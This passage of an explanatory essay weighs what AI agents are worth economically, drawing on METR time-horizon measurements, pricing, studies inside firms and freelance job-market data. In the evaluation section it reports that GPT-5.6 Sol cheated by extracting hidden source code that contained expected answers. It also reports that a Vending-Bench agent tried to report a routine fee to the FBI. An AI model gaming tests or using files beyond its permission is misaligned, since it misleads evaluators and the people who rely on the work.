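Which column matters depends on whether the buyer can check the result. At $50 an hour, the least METR pays its programmers, a 17.4-hour task costs $870, so under the adoption rule a buyer could spend up to $435 on running the agent and checking its work for a 50% chance of success. A 3.1-hour task costs $155, so an 80% chance of success justifies spending up to $124. A buyer who can check the work may therefore prefer to give the agent the longer task. Without a way to check, the buyer needs a success rate far above 80%. Extending Mythos Preview's curve to 99% reliability gives a task length of about three and a half minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

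A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a 17-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for 17 hours. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each solve one. Adding agents helps least with the kind of task METR uses, such as tracking down a series of faults where each repair reveals the next. A longer horizon is therefore mostly evidence of a better model, rather than of the ability to run for longer or work in parallel.

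By spring 2026 the test had barely enough long tasks to measure the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update includes longer tasks, for which most of the human times are estimates. It also includes some tasks that call for judgment.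 In one of these, models had to design new AI tests for METR to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), although Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar".

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so increasing the horizon from three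 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Agents can also pass a task without doing it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. The 11-hour figure should matter most to a buyer, since a program that passes its tests by copying the answers is useless. The agent could cheat only because it could open files it wasn't supposed to use, so tool access can inflate measured success rates as well as improve real performance.

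Agents do less well on the work that AI companies give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real research tasks. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for models of similar ability gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolated estimates rely on the models' scores on a broader index, so converting those scores to horizons may account for part of the gap.

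Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks are impossible. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 75%, so it would have no 80% horizon.

The figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also depend on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

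### Errors that add up

Long tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In Metavert's example, each step has a 95% chance of success, which gives a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. To complete 100 steps with 80% reliability, an agent would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

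This arithmetic assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. Suppose each step fails with probability *e*, and the agent catches a share *d* of its failures and repeats those steps until it finds no fault. The chance that a step ends with an uncaught error is then

*e*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *ed*).

With a per-step error rate *e* of 1%, catching half the errors raises the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 60%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 90%. The agent repeats only about one step in a hundred, so most of the extra work is checking.

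The difficulty is raising *d*. Software tests catch many errors, but an agent that misunderstood the client's brief will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews its work. An independent critic, like the one in the Remote Labor Index tests, is meant to raise *d*, but a critic that runs on the same model may share the misunderstanding.

Compounding explains only part of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate would then halve each time the task lengthened by one 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. In the table, it is only a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, but METR's figure is 3.1 hours.

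Some of the difference may be measurement error. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, with wide uncertainty about both. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would fall from 12.0 to 8.4 hours and the 80% horizon would rise from 70 to 84 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons would fall from ten to six, which is still twice what a constant failure rate predicts.

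A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failure depended only on the chance of a slip at each step, nearly all of the tasks would have mixed results.

### Longer runs with the same model

Time horizons compare different models, so testing the effect of more working time requires giving the same model more of it. The results so far are modest. The separate agents that Wang and colleagues tested gained less than one point when their time doubled from six to 12 hours.

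Effort settings are a related test because they control how much text a model produces before it answers. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to add to a real project, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model scored lower at maximum effort than at the cheaper setting just below it, where it reached 49.1%. Each acceptable change at maximum effort therefore cost more than $91, not counting the cost of review. The hardware that agents run on doesn't tire, but this doesn't mean that extra effort keeps improving their work.

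Running a business is a harder test of stamina, because orders, stock and cash carry over from one day to the next. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 in final cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that went wrong. Some agents forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, saw that the fee was still being charged and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

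These breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the context window filled up, so lack of space doesn't seem to have caused them. The agents rarely recovered, which fits the low *d* of an agent reviewing its own mistaken beliefs. Human shopkeepers also make mistakes about deliveries, but they usually check their stock before reporting a problem to the police.

Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, email suppliers, set prices and keep notes outside its context window. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. Being available at night did not help it avoid these mistakes.

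In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. As with the Remote Labor Index, these changes happened at the same time, so the trial can't show which of them reduced the losses. The trial also had no similar shop run by a person for comparison.

### What buyers pay for speed

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only an agent's speed and asks buyers whether they still want the slower version. Prices are the next best evidence. Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens for the fast mode of Fable 5.2, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, and $40 for the standard mode. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, compared the announcement with Anthropic's price list and gives the same figures. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 and also doubles in price in fast mode, according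 to Franzen. Fast Opus 5.5 therefore costs the same per token as standard Fable 5.2, so at that price a customer can choose between a faster model and a stronger one.

Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. O'Shei notes that the model produced 275 million tokens across the nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for other systems, so it is slow partly because it writes so much. If it spent all 45 minutes generating text, fast mode would cut the time to 18 minutes and double the bill. The customer would then pay an extra $26.54 to save 27 minutes, or about $59 per hour saved. If it spent half the time waiting for tools, fast mode would save only 13.5 minutes, at about $118 per hour saved.

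A bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour and can do other work in the meantime has no reason to pay for the fast mode. It is well worth its price to an online shop that may be losing thousands of dollars an hour because its checkout has failed, or to a project in which ten engineers are waiting for one result. These break-even figures show how much waiting must cost before the fast mode makes sense, but the price list doesn't show how many customers use it. The price also reflects both what it costs Anthropic to run the model faster and what customers are willing to pay.

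Heavy users seem to spend much of their money on running many tasks. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At Fable 5.2's average price per task, that would pay for more than 850 tasks, which would take one agent 27 days to do in sequence. To finish them in one day, a researcher would need at least 27 agents working at once, and a faster model would only reduce that number.

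None of these purchases involves choosing an agent over a person. When the alternative is a professional who needs a day, an agent that takes 45 minutes is already much faster, and cutting the wait to 18 minutes rarely changes the decision. In live conversation, a person can be faster than an agent. Fable 5.2 took over four minutes to begin its answer in the Artificial Analysis tests, and a caller who wants to cancel a stolen bank card would rather talk to a person. A company can use a quicker model instead. Mowshowitz quotes advice from Anthropic's developer blog to start with Sonnet 5.5 at low or medium effort when a person is waiting, along with the warning that a faster set-up "can miss more". Speed is a decisive advantage for the bank only if the quicker model still cancels the right card.

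## Agents at work inside firms

Price lists show what companies will pay for a faster agent, but not what they then do with their staff. The evidence on that comes from inside firms, and its strength varies. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose which job applicants would speak to an agent. Other studies follow workers who took up AI at different times, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. For some of the best-known cases, almost the only evidence is the company's own account. In the better studies, people mostly kept their jobs but spent more of their time checking.

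### An interviewer who is always available

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, they randomly divided about 67,000 job applications into three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed applicants in the first group by telephone, human recruiters interviewed those in the second, and those in the third could choose either. The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to offer the job.

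Applicants in the agent's group received an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% in the recruiters' group. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most recruiters at the company had expected the agent's interviews to be worse. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the agent.

Part of the agent's tirelessness was that it could call at any hour. Among people who applied online and eventually took a job, the median wait for a first interview was about 8 hours with the agent and 12 with a recruiter. But the median wait from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, probably because recruiters had to catch up on conversations they hadn't taken part in. The whole process took 22 days with the agent and 19 without, though the difference could be due to chance.

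If the agent had kept office hours, then, the hiring process would have lost a few hours out of three weeks. Availability may still have mattered to applicants, who often apply to several recruiters at once and may accept whichever offer comes first. "The attractiveness of AI is that it's always available," Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

Uniform conduct probably did more for the quality of hiring. The company had 131 recruiters assessing applicants. If one of them always asks about night shifts and another sometimes forgets, their notes differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicants. The agent asked its questions more consistently but still adapted them to the person. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, call this "controlled variance". They also found that the people hired through the agent were no less productive.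 The measured difference in thoroughness was small, though, with 42% of the agent's interviews covering enough topics to count as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. The agent was uniform both because every interview used a copy of the same interviewer and because it never got bored, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Recruiters assessed the interviews they had conducted, whereas someone who hadn't been there assessed each AI interview. Recruiters gave AI interviews higher scores but relied on those scores less and on the language test more. Some of the increase in offers could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant. To find out, the company would have to let recruiters assess one another's interviews.

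How much an AI interviewer saves depends on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the agent. At the lowest price the agent pays for itself after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest it never does. In a high-wage country, where a human interview might cost $6.37, the cheapest agent would pay for itself after 1,972. These estimates leave out the extra time recruiters need to review interviews they didn't conduct. At Philippine wages the agent saves at most $1.18 per interview, so the saving would disappear if reviewing the recording took a recruiter half as long as the interview.

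Recruiters stayed in charge of hiring, and the agent took over only their interviewing. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended. Random assignment makes this the firmest evidence in this section of what an agent does in a business. The study covers short, structured interviews for entry-level jobs, a kind of high-volume work that Jabarian thinks currently suits voice agents best.

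### From copying advice to replacing support staff

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an early case of a firm copying a skill, in customer support. A software company gave its support workers an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The assistant had learned from past conversations, especially those of the best workers. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting.

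The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average among 5,172 workers. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The assistant used a language model from the GPT-3 era, so the 15% gain is weak evidence about current systems, but how it spread knowledge still matters. A good support worker used to pass on useful phrases and shortcuts to a few colleagues over months. The assistant gave them to everyone at once, which is part of copyability. It copied only the advice, so a person still had to handle each conversation. If the number of customers had stayed the same, 15% more solutions per hour would have cut the hours needed by about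 13%.

The Swedish payments company Klarna went further and let an AI system talk to customers directly. It announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Klarna also said that customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and could get help at any hour. Its claims combined the effects of copyability, speed and tirelessness, and nobody outside the company could check how much each contributed.

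The figure of 700 described a workload, but some later accounts report it as a number of dismissals. The headline of Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, is Polish for "Klarna dismissed 700 workers". Klarna's headcount is also a poor measure of displacement. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of its investment in AI. According to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), he also attributed the fall to people leaving during a hiring freeze. A freeze reduces headcount whether or not software can do the work of those who leave. Klarna also bought much of its customer support from outside contractors, whose employees don't appear in its headcount.

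That same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Chum writes that the company had found it needed experts for complicated cases. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna with Ford among companies rehiring workers after AI fell short of expectations.

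Agents may have displaced workers even at a firm that later rehires. Klarna, for example, could need more people for disputed payments while its assistant went on answering questions about delivery dates. The share of chats an agent handles also overstates the labour it saves if people keep the harder ones. Suppose an agent handles two-thirds of chats, and each of the rest takes three times as long. The agent then saves only 40% of the hours. More copies of it wouldn't reduce the other 60%, because it doesn't handle the harder chats well enough.

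### Twice as many code changes

Software companies have adopted agents faster than most, and they keep detailed records. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use.

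Developers reached the target in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

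AI may not have caused the entire increase. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It could reflect the release of better AI models or something unrelated to AI, so the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times. Other statistical methods give a smaller and less certain effect. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because people with more work to do use AI more.

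Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI caused the whole increase of 23 pull requests, each extra one cost about $37 in computing, or 45 minutes of pay for a programmer earning $50 an hour. The records don't show how much of the gain came from one agent writing quickly and how much from developers running several at once.

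Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by letting software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with... | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
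| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were checking. The reversal rate also doesn't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage.

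The company apparently didn't use its gains to employ fewer programmers. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some were managers who had returned to programming. AI seems to have increased both the amount of software the company made and the amount of checking its employees had to do or skip.

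Other firms and projects show similar pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers with more pull requests to review seemed to turn to AI for help, but that AI review didn't remove the difficulty. Of the developers surveyed, 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is another task. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Of these changes, those by contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members. When people write code unaided, newcomers usually face more scrutiny than core members.

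### More code, few more releases

A merged change must go through more stages before it becomes part of a product that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI through all of these stages. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because many of those in the comparison group might have been using AI privately.

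The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return the finished changes. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version published for users.

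| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable. The first figure includes autonomous agents, while the second excludes them because they can't publish a release themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

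Suppose a developer maintains an app for tracking household bills. An agent can write a rent-splitting feature in ten minutes, but the developer still has to read the code, test it on old phones, check that the update preserves existing users' data, and decide whether anyone wants the feature. Ten such features in a day would require ten times as much reading and testing, and the developer might sensibly publish only one.

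Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the later stages. On their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing changed at those stages. Interactive agents did better than that because they also help with some of the later work, such as summarising changes for reviewers. The model simplifies by assuming that all the stages resemble one another, but it suggests that an agent that could take over testing would add more than a faster code writer, which would now add little.

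The developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps at the start of a busy period, which could distort the results. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% increase with interactive agents. The effect on releases is less certain. It built up gradually instead of jumping at adoption, and it was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of two rival agents. The data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

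This result is consistent with the doubling at the company that He and colleagues studied. They counted pull requests, and at that stage Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase, of about 150%. He and colleagues didn't measure how much more the company's customers received.

App stores give a rough idea of what reaches the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together collected about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Making more apps didn't win more users, either because many of the additional apps were poor or because users had no more time to discover them.

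The bottleneck gives employers a choice about staff. Eastwood reports Demirer's view that companies could first shrink their programming teams, then either retrain people for testing and maintenance or keep all their programmers and run more teams. Programmers lose work only if the company doesn't find enough other projects for them.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger change among the company's own employees, with a typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

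Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Writing code is also the stage of software development where AI has its largest effect. The developers in the GitHub study wrote about 17 times as many lines after adopting all three kinds of tool, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. They also make it easy to produce things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a dashboard that one person looks at once.

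Suppose an engineer used to split their time equally between code and other work, and that the two contribute equally to the result. If the new code is as valuable per line as the old, then in a standard economic model eight times as much code raises overall output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This changes surprisingly little if code and other work are harder to substitute for each other, as long as engineers move their time to where it is most useful. With the elasticity of ½ from the earlier weak-link example, output still rises to about 2.75 times its old level, but an hour of coding must be 23 times as productive as before to yield that much code. With an elasticity of 0.25, it would have to be about 270 times as productive, which is hard to believe.

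So either code can replace other work more easily at Anthropic than on GitHub, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones. If half of the new lines added nothing, engineers would have four times as much useful code, and under the first model, output would only double. Even that would be remarkable for a company of highly paid specialists, but the calculation can't establish that it happened, because it relies on a line count and an assumed value per line.

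Employees' own estimates of how much AI increases their output are inconclusive. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. People have misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed before. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools and people's skill in using them have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but self-assessments are probably still unreliable.

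Anthropic's examples are more informative about displacement than its averages. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Tirelessness and speed clearly helped with so many small repairs, but no employee lost four years of work, because the company has long put off clean-up jobs of this kind and would not have assigned this one to anyone.

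Anthropic expects engineers to stop writing code and spend their time reviewing it once AI writes code as well as they do. If Claude writes code faster than people can read it, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck. An automated reviewer already examines every proposed change. Anthropic's test on old code showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. The reviewer is useful because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but it would still have missed most of them.

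All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product it is describing, and there is no comparison group. They are still useful because Anthropic's staff use new models before anyone else does, and because the company points out weaknesses in its own numbers. The figures show that agents produce a great deal of code there, but not how much more the company achieves as a result or how many engineers it would otherwise have hired.

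### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

The fast step and the slow one are easier to tell apart in computer security, because different people do them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious ones. Searching is easy to divide among parallel agents. The people who maintain the software do most of the repairs. They have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a correction, make sure it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

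If each flaw took one maintainer a day to confirm, correct and test, ten thousand flaws would take about 40 years of full-time work. Anthropic can start another hundred agents searching within hours, but a project with two volunteer maintainers can't recruit more that quickly. Until maintainers catch up, an attacker running similar agents may find the same flaws.

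## Freelance markets and employment data

A firm's internal records show how its staff spend their time, but seldom whether it would have hired more people without AI. Job advertisements and payrolls cover many employers, so they can show a fall in demand for a kind of work. The earliest signs of such a fall came from freelance platforms, where clients hire for days or weeks and can stop at any time. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that ordinary employment contracts adjust slowly and bundle many tasks, so AI can take over part of a job without any change in employment statistics. However, market data can show that clients stopped hiring translators, but not what they used instead.

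### Comparing two changes

Most of the freelance studies use difference-in-differences, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Suppose clients post 200 translation jobs a week before the release of ChatGPT and 180 a week afterwards. Over the same months, weekly posts for video editing, which ChatGPT can't do, rise from 100 to 120. Translation posts fell by 10%, but if they had grown by 20%, as video editing posts did, there would be 240 a week. The actual figure of 180 is 25% lower, and researchers using this method would attribute the whole 25% to ChatGPT.

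The 25% estimate is right only if translation and video editing would have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two moved together before the release. The comparison also fails if ChatGPT affects video editing. For example, if clients spend what they save on translation on more videos, ChatGPT caused some of the 20% growth, and 25% is too high. If AI had reduced both kinds of work equally, the comparison would show no effect.

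### After ChatGPT and the image generators

The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared between April and July 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less affected occupations. Designers and artists lost about the same amount after the image generators came out. The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on the platform, so 5.2% was roughly $10. The sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, so the true losses were probably larger.

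Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance platform they don't name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen 21% more than posts for data entry, video and audio work. Relative to that same comparison group, posts fell by 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. After the release of AI image generators, posts fell by 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. Posts fell furthest in the kinds of work for which Google searches about ChatGPT had risen most, which makes it less likely that the declines after its release were a coincidence.

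A 21% fall in job posts can coincide with a much smaller fall in jobs per freelancer. As few as a quarter of the posts led to a hire, so many of the missing posts might never have produced a job. Freelancers who gave up also left more work for the others. In addition, Hui and colleagues had only five months of data after the release.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than three million freelance job posts into 116 kinds of work. They called a kind "substitutable" if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert. After ChatGPT's release, posts for unaffected work, where it was little help, rose by 17%, and posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected work. These figures imply that substitutable posts fell by 11% in absolute terms, since 1.17 × 0.76 is 0.89, although Teutloff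 and colleagues subtract one percentage from the other and give 7%. Relative to unaffected work, posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59% and posts for translation between Western European languages by 23%, while posts for building AI chatbots, which copywriters couldn't do unless they could program, nearly tripled.

ChatGPT at that time was a chatbot with no access to a client's files or website, so somebody had to type the request and paste the answer where it belonged. That took only a minute, so this kind of work could disappear even without tool access. ChatGPT was, however, easy to copy. By January 2023 an estimated 100 million people a month were using it, and no training scheme could have produced that many copywriters in two months. It was also fast, available at night and free. Everyone gained all of these advantages on the same day, so we can't tell from the studies which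 of them mattered most.

### Short jobs and long ones

Teutloff and colleagues also split the posts by how long clients expected the work to take. The table shows the study's estimates converted to percentages, with approximate 95% ranges.

| Expected length of the job | Substitutable posts, relative to unaffected work | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | −37% to −11% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | −29% to +6% |
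| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | −23% to +2% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | −21% to +12% |

Only the fall in short jobs is well established, although the estimated declines shrink steadily as jobs get longer. One explanation is output quality, since the first ChatGPT could write a product description but would have struggled to keep a long manuscript consistent, partly because of its limited context window.

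Another possible explanation is the cost of hiring. Suppose a client whose time is worth $40 an hour spends an hour and a half posting a job, reading the bids and briefing a freelancer. That adds $60, which more than doubles the cost of a $50 product description but adds only about 1% to the cost of a $5,000 staff handbook. A chatbot that answers at once saves the client this trouble, so speed and availability matter most on the smallest jobs. If longer projects were protected because AI's work on them wasn't good enough, they may have lost that protection since then, as the agents in the 2026 Remote Labor Index tests did no worse on long projects than on short ones.

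### Less work, and less reward for skill

Clients didn't clearly offer less for the jobs that remained. The average budget for substitutable work fell by about 12% relative to unaffected work, but this could be chance. Applicants per post rose by 22%, because roughly the same number of people were competing for fewer jobs. The journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports more competition. Teutloff and colleagues cite two other platform studies on pay. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no fall in the value of projects, while *AI and Jobs* (2023), which chose translation because displacement should be easiest to see there, found that translators got less work and lower pay. On most of this evidence, freelancers lost income mainly because they had less work.

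Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past earnings, ratings and hourly rate, and found that those who ranked highest lost at least as much as the rest. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win from the freelancer's profile and hourly rate, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, education, experience and ratings fell by 7.8% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, compared with a kind that had no exposure, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the change was still growing at the end of the study.

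Copyability is a natural explanation. If every copywriter can use the same model, their drafts become more alike, and clients have less reason to pay extra for the best one. Clients may also have stopped trusting profiles that AI could have written. The data are also limited because Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile and price only as it stood in March 2026, so they had to explain a contract from 2021 partly by what the freelancer wrote about themselves later.

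Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers who do AI work on its platform earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The company profits from this work, and the freelancers who do it may have been better paid before they took it up.

### Three cents on the dollar

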